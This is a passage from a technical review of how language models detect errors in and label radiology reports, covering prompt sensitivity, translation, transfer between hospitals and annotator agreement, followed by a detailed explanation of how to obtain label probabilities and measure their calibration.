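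All the errors in the main test were synthetic, which probably favoured the trained models. Their training errors came from the same program, whereas the prompted models were given only a description or a few examples. The researchers checked whether the small models had just learned patterns specific to that program. A simple method that matched keywords and shared words was right only 64% of the time, so the task required more than matching words. But when the researchers kept certain pairs of words, such as "mild" and "severe", out of the training errors, the 15-million-weight model's detection rate for errors using those words fell by 1.5 to 24.5 points, depending on the pair.

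The researchers also found seven real errors, which clinicians had corrected in later notes. The best small model and Llama each caught four, and both missed a report where the radiologist had left out a negation. Seven cases are too few to show which approach is better, but the ten-point gap does not appear in them.

### Real errors

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied real errors on a much larger scale. Two senior radiologists read 95,582 Chinese X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one hospital and found errors in 4.6%. The researchers first tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 of these reports. Those two models are much newer than the ones in most studies of radiology reports. The open-weight model Qwen3 performed best, with an accuracy of 0.96.

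This is weak evidence that Qwen3 is better than the newer models, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.95 if the 10,000 reports had the same error rate as the rest. On the full set, Qwen3 did far better than such a program. It caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained one. It was best at catching mistakes visible in a few words, such as a wrong unit, and weaker at catching contradictions between a finding and the conclusion.

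Others have had much less success with real reports. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, gave 1,000 American reports to OpenAI's o3 with a single prompt. It flagged 191, and only 12 (6.3%) contained a real error. They then split the job into three steps. A cheap model removed headings and other text outside the findings and impression, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 checked the list in a separate prompt. This version flagged 88 reports, of which 14 (15.9%) had real errors. Reviewers read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors neither version caught. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, also reported a negative result for models given no worked examples.

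Part of the difference between 90% and 16% comes from prevalence, since errors seem to have been rarer in the American reports. The studies also defined errors differently, so a model could behave the same way in both and get very different scores. Wang and colleagues included typing mistakes and wrongly numbered conclusions. Kim and colleagues counted only errors that changed the meaning, so when o3 flagged a report where the word "tube" was missing from "chest tube removal", they treated it as a false alarm.

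### Rewording the prompt

The baseline prompt in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* asked whether the conclusion was consistent with the findings. It then explained when to answer "true", followed by when to answer "false". In one variant, the researchers put the explanation of "false" first and kept every word the same. Gemma's false-positive rate rose from 16.3% to 71.1%. The table shows this rate for some of the prompts:

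| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.3% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| "False" explained before "true" | 71.1% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Model told that it is a radiologist | 22.9% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| Model told to keep false alarms low | 8.1% | 18.6% | 14.2% |
| Three worked examples | 4.9% | 14.3% | 15.4% |

(The last two prompts also contained other additions, so those rows don't isolate one change.)

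Gemma and Qwen may tend to choose the option listed first, which here was "false", meaning that the report has an error. Llama moved slightly the other way, so this can't be a general rule. Telling a model that it is a radiologist, a common piece of prompting advice, increased false alarms in all three.

A single accuracy figure can hide these changes. Across the 12 prompts, Llama's balanced accuracy stayed between 77% and 84%, while its false-positive rate ranged from 6.8% to 39.1%. The prompts that produced more false positives usually caught more errors too, and the two effects partly cancelled out in balanced accuracy. A hospital might be able to check all the flagged reports at the lowest false-positive rate but not at the highest.

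Prompts can also leave out rules that the model needs. In *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 2,100 heart CT reports into the seven main categories of CAD-RADS, a standard scale for narrowed heart arteries. Category 1 means a narrowing of 1% to 24%, category 2 means 25% to 49%, and the higher categories also depend on which arteries are narrowed and how many. With a short prompt that named the scale but didn't explain it, GPT-4o chose the right category for 53.6% of the reports.

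Rong and colleagues cite two earlier studies that gave GPT-4o more guidance and found accuracies of 87% and 93%. In a third, better prompting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 14% to 98%. The studies used different reports, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference, but Rong and colleagues consider it the leading explanation. GPT-4o's mistakes are consistent with this. It put 78% of the category 1 reports in category 2, which suggests that it could roughly identify what the scale measures but could not apply the cut-offs reliably.

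More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the labels. Passweg and colleagues had five models write out their reasoning before giving the label, and four improved, but gpt-oss-120B did not. Puttkammer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on 111 reports that seemed to cover several examinations. It chose the best templates for 45 reports at the lowest level, 47 at the middle one and 41 at the highest. These differences could easily be due to chance.

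### Language and local terms

Many of the best-known datasets are in English, and so is most of the text that developers train models on. Reports in other languages can be translated into English first, but *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* tested this on Dutch reports and found no overall benefit. When Llama translated the reports itself, its labels were about as accurate as on the Dutch originals for most findings. Accuracy was significantly worse for about half of the variables when a small translation program, OPUS-MT, translated them. A researcher who compared 50 reports rated 94% of Llama's translations as good and 26% of OPUS-MT's.

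Even good translations caused one serious failure. Radiologists at the clinic use the word "splinterinfarcten" for small, streak-like infarcts, often in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Llama often translated this as "small infarct", which omits the shape that defines the category. Balanced accuracy for this finding fell from 66% on the Dutch reports to 37% on the translations. Accuracy recovered to 65% when the researchers added an instruction to translate the word as "splinter infarct".

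That repair only works if someone knows which word is causing trouble. The problem would barely change an average over 24 findings, and the English text would look fine to a reader who hadn't seen the original. Worked examples in Dutch helped more. With three similar reports in the prompt, the model reached 86% on splinter infarcts without translation.

### Moving to another hospital

Wording also varies between hospitals that share a language. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 on 44,839 reports from a second hospital in the same Chinese province. The same two radiologists labelled the reports from both hospitals using the same rules, so a change in labelling habits is unlikely to explain a difference in performance. Accuracy at the second hospital rounded to 100%, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Nearly all the reports were free of errors, so misclassifying a few more of the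 faulty ones hardly changed plain accuracy.

The loss was uneven. At the second hospital, Qwen3's macro F1 was 0.97 for chest reports with errors and 0.84 for spine reports with errors. Spine reports were also the hardest at the first hospital. Wang and colleagues point to the long descriptions of wear and tear and the many words radiologists use for the same thing, such as "osteophyte" and "spur". Both hospitals are affiliated with Kunming Medical University, so the drop could be larger at a hospital with different training and customs.

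### Changing the model, or running it again

Newer models can be much more accurate. Rong and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 80.2% of the time on the heart CT reports, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o with the same short prompt. DeepSeek-R1 reached 82.6%. But they ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in modes that reason before answering and GPT-4o in its standard mode, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the reasoning rather than the model.

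Replacing a model can also change the type of error while accuracy stays almost the same. In the cancer reports that Passweg and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the spread of the disease correctly 97.6% and 95.7% of the time. When gpt-oss-120B labelled an organ as having metastases, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% for Llama. Llama's errors in the lungs and lymph nodes were mostly false positives, while gpt-oss-120B mostly missed metastases there. A researcher who switched from gpt-oss-120B to Llama halfway through a study could see an apparent rise in metastases caused only by the change of model.

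A hospital may not get to choose whether its hosted model changes. Dorfner and colleagues warn that providers update their models and withdraw old versions, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rong and colleagues used web pages that showed a name such as "ChatGPT-5" but not which version was running.

Published results also lag behind the newest models. Several of the 2026 studies used gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, or versions of Llama from 2024. Newer models would probably do better on tasks such as CAD-RADS, where the rules are clear but the older models failed to apply them. It is less clear that they would do better where the report itself is ambiguous.

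Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same report, because it normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Most of these groups used zero or close to it, so we can learn little from their results about how often labels change between runs. Rong and colleagues had no access to the setting and submitted each report only once, so they couldn't measure this either. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't prevent the other kinds of instability, and Gemma's false-positive rate rose to 71% at that setting.

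### Where the experts disagree

All these scores depend on human labels, and people disagree about some findings much more than others. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the Dutch study, two annotators who both read 100 reports had a kappa of 1.0 for the Fazekas score but 0.59 for infarcts in the brain's outer layer. For those infarcts, one annotator matched the final agreed label 91% of the time, while the other annotator and the model each matched it 81% of the time. A model that scored 95% on this finding might only be reproducing the habits of whoever settled the disagreements.

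Kappa is hard to interpret for rare findings because one or two reports can determine its value. For example, if two people label 100 reports, they might agree that 97 are negative and one is positive, and disagree about the other two, each calling one of them positive. They agree on 98% of the reports, but chance alone would give about 96%, so kappa is only 0.49. The lowest kappa in the study was 0.39, for iron deposits on the surface of the brain, yet the model matched the agreed label every time.

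The two senior radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study agreed on 98% of the reports from the first hospital, but their agreement on the positive cases alone, the reports with an error, was 79%. Qwen3's 99% detection rate therefore describes how well it matched the decisions they reached after discussion. Either radiologist working alone would have produced a noticeably different list of reports with errors.

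When comparing people with models, how the reference standard was made matters most for treatment response. The two coders in Passweg and colleagues' study gave the same answer for only 76.2% of the reports. Answers they agreed on became the reference standard, and a senior oncologist decided the rest. This favors the coders, because an answer they both got wrong counts as right. If the oncologist had always sided with one coder or the other, their average accuracy would have been about 88%, however many mistakes they shared. The reported 86.0% is close to that, so the real gap between the coders and the best model could be smaller than eight points.

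By contrast, the two radiologists who graded the heart CT reports for Rong and colleagues chose the same category for 2,088 of the 2,100, so a vague standard can't explain the models' errors. GPT-4o placed 127 of the 900 most serious cases in a lower-risk category, compared with 37 for GPT-5 and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. Of the 127 patients GPT-4o graded lower, 65 had an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries with injected dye) within three months, and for 56 of them the angiogram supported the radiologists' more serious grade.

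## Where does a label's probability come from, and how is it tested?

A language model answers in text, so a label such as "pneumothorax: present" doesn't come with a probability. Developers have four main ways to get one: read the probabilities the model computes for its next token, ask the model to write a probability, train a small classifier on the model's activations, or run the model several times and count how often it gives the same label. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same report. To check which methods are reliable, researchers compare their probabilities with expert labels over many reports.

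### Token probability

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit of token *k*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program reads the probability of each permitted answer at the position where the model writes its label. It then rescales (renormalises) these probabilities to add up to 100%, as constrained decoding does. When each answer is a single token, this gives the same result as applying softmax to the logits of the permitted answers alone. If "present", "absent", "uncertain" and "unmentioned" have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. For an answer that takes several tokens, the program multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens.

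In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, the models had to answer "true" or "false" and gave almost all of the probability to those two words, so renormalising made no difference.

This method requires the model's logits or a service that returns token probabilities. The result measures how likely the model is to continue that particular prompt with one answer rather than the others, which may differ from the chance that the label is right. If the model reasons in writing first, that reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model produces the label, so the label's probability may be close to 100% even if the reasoning was very uncertain.

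### Stated probability

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. Strong, Men and Noble (2024) give the prompt they used for this in *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a companion to their other paper on spinal MRI reports. It requires a number above 50% if the model thinks spinal narrowing is present and below 50% if not. This keeps the number consistent with the label but prevents the model from reporting an even chance.

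Asking for a probability in the answer works with any model, including hosted ones that return only text. But the model generates that number as text, and nothing in the method ensures that labels given 90% are right nine times out of ten. In Strong and colleagues' study, the number can also change between runs because they used a temperature of 0.8.

Developers also have to specify whether they want the model's confidence in its label or the probability that the finding is present. A model that is 90% confident in the label "absent" is giving the finding a 10% chance of being present. Storing both kinds of number in the same column makes the results meaningless. Rating scales are even harder to interpret, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage until someone checks how often answers rated 4 are right. When the PET/CT researchers asked for confidence from 1 to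 5, more than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

### Hidden-state classifier

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, or vector. These activations may contain information about the label that the written answer leaves out. Strong and colleagues used them in three steps:

1. They took the final-layer vector for each token in the model's answer. In their 13-billion-weight model, each vector had 5,120 numbers.
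2. They averaged the vectors over all the tokens, which gave one vector per answer, whatever its length.
3. They trained a small neural network with three layers to predict the expert label from that vector. Its output is a probability between 0 and 1.

The network learned from 360 labelled examples, a fifth of the 1,800 in the dataset (18 for each of the 100 reports).

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on hospital records instead of imaging reports. They turned measurements such as blood pressure into sentences, combined the token vectors by taking the largest value at each position instead of the average, and trained a standard classifier, XGBoost, on the result.

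This method requires expert labels and access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open-weight model locally. The classifier's probability reflects how often similar activations went with a positive label in the training data. This gives it an advantage over the other methods, because the training data include information about how common each finding is. But the probabilities could be less accurate at a hospital where the finding is much rarer or radiologists write differently.

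### Agreement between repeated answers

The program can also submit the same report several times, at a temperature above zero, and count the labels. If 12 of 20 runs return "present", the majority share is 60%. That figure ignores how the other eight runs split, so some researchers use a score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

agreement = 1 − *H* ÷ log₂ *k*

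Here *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that returned label *i*, and *k* is the number of permitted labels. The score is 1 if every run agrees and 0 if the runs split evenly among all the labels. With four labels, if 12 runs return "present" and eight return "uncertain", the score is 0.51. If the eight split evenly between "uncertain" and "absent", the score falls to 0.31. These scores are not probabilities, so labels with a score of 0.51 need not be right 51% of the time.

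Developers can vary the wording of a prompt instead of running the same prompt repeatedly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues gave models eight versions of the same question and measured how often the answers agreed. This tests sensitivity to wording, which repeated runs of one prompt can't do because they test only the randomness in how the model picks tokens.

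Both versions need only the finished text, but they take a lot of computing time. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on quiz cases with images. GPT-5 took about 71 seconds per case for one answer and 29 minutes for 20. About ten answers were enough to give stable results. Ten runs per report would have turned the 1,680 hours that Puttkammer and colleagues needed for the Munich archive into almost two years on the same processor.

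Agreement between runs measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model always misreads "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as "no pneumothorax", all 20 runs will return "absent".

### What calibration means

A labeller is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Formally, for every probability *p* between 0 and 1:

P(*Y* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*

*Y* is 1 if the experts say the finding is present, and *p̂* is the labeller's probability. Of the reports where the labeller gives pneumothorax a 30% chance, 30% should describe one.

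Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a slightly different definition, based only on the probability of the label the model chose. Of 100 labels with a confidence of 80%, 80 should be right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls this "top-label" calibration and notes that it is a weaker condition because it ignores the probabilities of the other labels. A model could meet it and still give misleading probabilities for "uncertain" whenever it chooses "present".

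Calibration describes a group of labels, so researchers cannot check it on a single report. A labeller may never give the same probability twice, so they group similar probabilities and check calibration only approximately.

Here is an invented example that the rest of this section will use. A labeller reads 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe a pneumothorax, and gives only three different probabilities:

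| Probability of pneumothorax | Reports | Truly positive | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 2% | 0 points |
| 65% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 45 points |
| 95% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 45 points |

The 2% group is perfectly calibrated. The other two groups are badly overconfident, and only half of the reports given a 95% probability describe a pneumothorax.

### Calibration and discrimination

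Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a random positive report gets a higher probability than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers can also use AUROC to test whether right labels get higher confidence than wrong ones. This second use matters more for choosing which labels a person should check.

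The labeller in the example has an AUROC of 0.79. Replacing its 65% with 20% and its 95% with 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC would stay the same because the reports would still be ranked in the same order. A program that gave every report a 5% chance of pneumothorax would also be perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the reports are positive. Its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would be useless for finding the positive reports.

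When Gao and colleagues used token probabilities to predict three diagnoses, every patient got a probability between 32.3% and 33.7%. The average AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, yet the calibration error for sepsis was only 0.07. About 43% of the patients had sepsis, so a guess of one in three was not far off on average. For heart failure, which 11% had, the same guess gave errors of 0.21 and 0.25 with the two models tested. The calibration error depended mainly on how close the prevalence was to a third.

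The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. Sharma and colleagues had six models sort published case reports into seven diagnoses. On average, agreement between repeated answers had a lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.19 compared with 0.33), and the repeated answers were right more often (77% of the time compared with 46%). But agreement was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.76 for token probabilities.

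### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A reliability diagram graphs calibration. Researchers sort the labels into bins by probability, often ten of equal width, and plot each bin's average probability against its observed frequency. If the labeller is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The example would have one point on the diagonal and two far below it.

Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each bin. A point based on four reports can look as important as one based on 900. The PET/CT researchers dealt with this by scaling each point to its number of cases and adding a chart of the number in each bin. Error bars also help. With 40 reports, an observed frequency of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%, which is wide but still excludes the 95% probability that the labeller gave.

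The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p̂*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The example scores 0.0575, which is worse than the 0.0475 scored by a program that always answers 5%. When a finding is rare, even a useless labeller gets a low Brier score, so researchers should also report this baseline.

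The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For a labeller that gives only a few distinct probabilities, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups, and uncertainty depends only on the prevalence. In the example, the score is 0.0203 − 0.0103 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The labeller separates the reports to some extent, but its overconfidence raises the score by more than this separation lowers it. With corrected probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, the score would fall to 0.0372.

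### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary. It is the average gap in a reliability diagram, weighted by the share of labels in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |observed frequencyᵦ − average probabilityᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of labels in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. With ten bins of equal width, the example works out as follows:

ECE = 0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.45 + 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.045

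The 100 reports that the labeller flagged as probable cases, the ones that someone might act on, have a gap of 45 points. The average gap is only 4.5 points because 90% of the weight falls on reports that the labeller confidently and correctly treated as very unlikely to be positive.

In practice, a labeller's predictions are often spread very unevenly across the bins. In the PET/CT study, every model except the smallest had between 80% and 98% of its predictions in the lowest and highest of ten bins, so its ECE depended almost entirely on whether those predictions were right.

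Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, describe further problems with fixed bins. Errors can cancel out inside a bin. Suppose that 100 labels have a probability of 62% and 92 are positive, while another 100 have a probability of 68% and 38 are positive. Each group is off by 30 points, but the bin's average probability and its share of positives are both 65%, so it shows no error. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so the error measured in each bin is less certain. Even with perfect calibration, a bin of ten labels at 50% would be off by about 12 points on average by chance. Han and colleagues had only 94 cases, and one of their ECEs, 0.098, had a confidence interval of 0.074 to 0.211.

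Repeating the analysis with different numbers of bins shows whether the conclusions depend on that choice. The PET/CT researchers tried between 5 and 50 bins, and the ranking of the models didn't change. *VOLTA* (2026) mentions cumulative measures, which avoid bins altogether by sorting the cases by probability and tracking the running difference between predicted and observed positives.

Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. It takes a plain average of the gaps and repeats this for each possible label. This avoids nearly empty bins, and in their tests the ranking of methods depended less on the number of bins. But it doesn't solve the problem in the example. With ten bins, each would hold 100 reports. Every report in the first nine would have a predicted probability of 2%, and if the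 positives were spread evenly, those bins would have no gap. The last bin would hold all 100 flagged reports, with an average probability of 77% and an observed frequency of 32%. The ACE would be 0.1 × 0.45, which is 0.045 again.

The maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin alone. In the example it is 0.45, which makes the problem obvious. In practice, the worst bin is often the one with the fewest predictions, so the PET/CT researchers ignored bins with fewer than 200. That was reasonable with 11,500 test reports, but in the example it would remove both bad bins and leave a maximum error of zero.

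### Giving small bins more weight

About 95% of the labels in Strong and colleagues' spinal data were negative, so they faced the same problem as in the example. They proposed an "imbalanced" ECE, which changes the weight of each bin to:

(1 − γ) × (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) + γ ÷ *M*

*M* is the number of bins, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary ECE, and at γ = 1 every bin counts equally. Strong and colleagues used ten bins and γ = 0.3, so each bin has a weight of at least 0.03. In the example:

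| Bin | ECE weight | Imbalanced weight | Gap | Contribution to imbalanced ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.90 | 0.660 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–70% | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.45 | 0.0324 |
| 90–100% | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.45 | 0.0261 |
| Seven empty bins | 0 | 0.210 | none | 0 |

The total is about 0.059, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary ECE. The change is in the right direction, because the many easy negatives can no longer reduce the weight of the flagged reports to almost nothing. But a reader who saw only the 0.059 still wouldn't suspect that half of the 95% predictions are wrong.

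The result also depends on choices that have no obvious right answer. With γ = 1, it would be 0.09. Empty bins also take up weight but have no gap to measure. Leaving them out and dividing γ among the three occupied bins would double the original result to 0.12.

For the same reason, using more bins can lower the imbalanced ECE. If empty bins count as zero, the imbalanced ECE in the example is 0.086 with five bins, 0.045 with 20 (the same as the ordinary ECE) and 0.037 with 50. With 50 bins, the labeller therefore looks better calibrated after the correction than before it. Two papers that report an "imbalanced ECE" are comparable only if they use the same number of bins and treat empty bins the same way.

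The ECE also depends on which probability goes into the bins. If researchers used the confidence in the chosen label, the 900 negatives would have a confidence of 98% and share the top bin with the 40 reports at 95%. The mostly correct negatives would then hide the false alarms, and the ECE for the imbalanced set would be 0.046.

No choice of bin weights accounts for how much harm an error does. If 36 of the 900 low-probability reports were positive instead of 18, the calibration gap in that bin would be only two percentage points, but the labeller would miss twice as many collapsed lungs.

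### One finding at a time

Most labellers cover a dozen or more findings, and pooling them can hide calibration errors, just as a wide bin can. Suppose a labeller assigns an 80% probability of pleural effusion to 100 reports and an 80% probability of pneumothorax to another 100. If effusion is present in 95 of the first group and pneumothorax in 65 of the second, the pooled frequency is exactly 80%. The labeller looks perfectly calibrated, although its probabilities are 15 points too low for effusion and 15 points too high for pneumothorax.

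Nixon and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in a test on ordinary photographs. A standard correction reduced the pooled ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they measured each category separately and averaged the results, the error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that calibration varied widely between medical conditions. Their models predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-ray images, not from report text. The model that used only the images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, but the ECE for individual conditions ranged from 0.030 to 0.189.

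They also calculated ECE for only the patients who had each condition. For their main model, it averaged 0.49, compared with 0.02 for all patients, which they interpret as severe overconfidence. The comparison is misleading because it groups patients by the true answer, while calibration groups them by the prediction. If a model gives 100 patients an 8% chance of having a condition and eight of them have it, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet those eight would all count as large errors. A high figure shows that the model gives many true cases a low probability, which can happen because the condition is rare and hard to detect.

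Reporting each finding separately requires more expert labels. In a random sample of 1,000 reports, a finding present in 1% of them would have about ten positive cases, too few to fill a reliability diagram. Researchers can use fewer bins, add reports that the labeller flagged, or combine similar findings. If they add flagged reports, they have to reweight the results to match the original mix of reports, because the extra positives would otherwise raise the observed frequencies. Readers still need the number of reports and positive cases behind each figure, since a low ECE for a finding with ten positive cases is weak evidence of good calibration.

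## How far off are the probabilities, and why?

On radiology reports, researchers have measured expected calibration errors (ECE) from about 0.01 to 0.35, which means the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranges from 1 to 35 percentage points. Probabilities that a model writes in its answer are often the least accurate, and the most accurate come from small models trained directly on correct labels. Most of the known errors are overconfidence, though one of the largest is probably underconfidence. The causes of these errors are much less certain than the errors themselves.

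### Spinal MRI reports

Strong and colleagues compared stated probabilities with those of a hidden-state classifier on 540 test labels from their spinal MRI reports, nearly all of them negative. The table shows the results for their 13-billion-weight model before and after fine-tuning, and for the 70-billion-weight model that wrote its training answers:

| Model | Source of the probability | F1 | ECE | Imbalanced ECE |
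|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | Stated | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 13B, untuned | Hidden-state classifier | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 70B, untuned | Stated | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 70B, untuned | Hidden-state classifier | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 13B, tuned | Stated | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 13B, tuned | Hidden-state classifier | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 13B, tuned | Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

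(These F1 scores seem to average the results for positive and negative labels, so answering "absent" every time would score about 0.49.)

Fine-tuning made the small model's written labels much more accurate, with F1 rising from 0.61 to 0.88, but the ECE of its stated probabilities hardly changed. The imbalanced ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.23, so the rarer high probabilities may have improved a little. A hospital that checked only the new model's accuracy could easily assume its probabilities had improved just as much.

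The training answers probably explain this, because the 70B model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.27. The researchers' filter removed answers with the wrong label, but an answer that gave an absent finding a 30% chance would pass as easily as one that gave it 2%. The small model learned to imitate the probabilities along with the labels.

These errors must have been mostly underconfidence. The tuned model's precision and recall imply that about 98% of its labels were right. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for only about two of the 27 points. The model must usually have given findings it labelled absent a roughly 25% or 30% chance of being present, when almost none were.

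The hidden-state classifier's imbalanced ECE of 0.08 is more informative than its nearly perfect ECE of 0.01, because so few labels were positive. The test set had only about 27 positive labels, so a few of them could change the imbalanced ECE noticeably.

The comparison also favours the classifier, because it learned from expert labels and the untuned models didn't. Some of its advantage may therefore come from those labels rather than from the activations. Averaging the classifier's probability with the model's stated probability gave the most accurate labels, but raised the ECE to 0.14, halfway between the classifier's ECE and that of the stated probabilities.

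Strong and colleagues say they split the data randomly into training and test sets, but they don't specify in their main paper whether they kept all 18 labels from each of the 100 reports together. If they didn't, they may have tested the classifier on some of the reports it was trained on, which would inflate its results. Both language models are also based on Llama 2, a 2023 model, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models.

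### PET/CT and chest X-ray reports

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, which tested error checking rather than labelling, asked the three large models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, using 1 or 2 when the evidence was ambiguous and 4 or 5 when it was explicit. More than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3.

Accuracy generally rose with the ratings, but Qwen and Llama gave 5 so often that there were few lower ratings to compare. The researchers suspected that telling the models they were radiologists had inflated the ratings, so they also tried the prompt without that line, but most ratings were still 5.

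Asking for a confidence rating can also change the labels. Llama wrongly flagged 27.3% of the correct reports when the prompt listed examples of errors, and 39.1% when the researchers added a request for a rating to nearly the same prompt.

The researchers also measured the calibration of the models' token probabilities:

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| BERT, 15 to 94 million weights | 0.027 to 0.033 |
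| Qwen3-32B | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.137 |
| BERT, 6 million weights | 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.185 |

The larger BERT models also had smaller errors than the language models in their worst bins. Training on the task produced both good labels and good probabilities, unlike in the spinal study. One plausible reason is that BERT's training compares its probability directly with the correct answer and penalises confident errors, whereas the tuned spinal model was only trained to reproduce numbers generated by another model. This doesn't guarantee calibration, though, because the smallest BERT was trained the same way and was not well calibrated.

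All these figures come from a test set in which 74% of the reports contained an error, far more than a hospital would see. Of the reports Llama flagged with its best prompt, 94% did contain an error. If only 4% of reports had an error and Llama's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 20% of the flagged reports would contain one. A probability of 95% that was accurate on the test set would then be far too high.

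Shetty and colleagues found that RadAnnotate's calibration on chest X-ray reports varied widely by type of finding. Before any correction, the ECE was 0.07 for observations that were definitely present and 0.35 for uncertain ones. Only 49% of the phrases that the "uncertain" model picked out were right. The 0.35 is a rough estimate because uncertain phrases appeared in only about a tenth of the 511 test sentences, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

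*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that rates the factual accuracy of sentences in radiology reports. Its uncorrected probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119. On a separate dataset, one version of Jev scored whole reports by how many errors they contained. The reports with the highest scores averaged 8.5 errors by Jev's count and 5.3 by experts' count.

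### Stated confidence on other medical questions

Newer models have been tested more on medical exam questions than on report labelling. Exam questions test medical knowledge with a fixed set of options, while labelling requires interpreting a text, so the size of the errors may differ between the two.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the ECE that each model would have had if it had answered "100" every time:

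| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

A model that is right more than 90% of the time can get an ECE below 0.10 just by claiming to be certain of every answer. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models, yet its ECE was almost the same as if it had always claimed certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano improved the most on the ECE they would have had with constant certainty.

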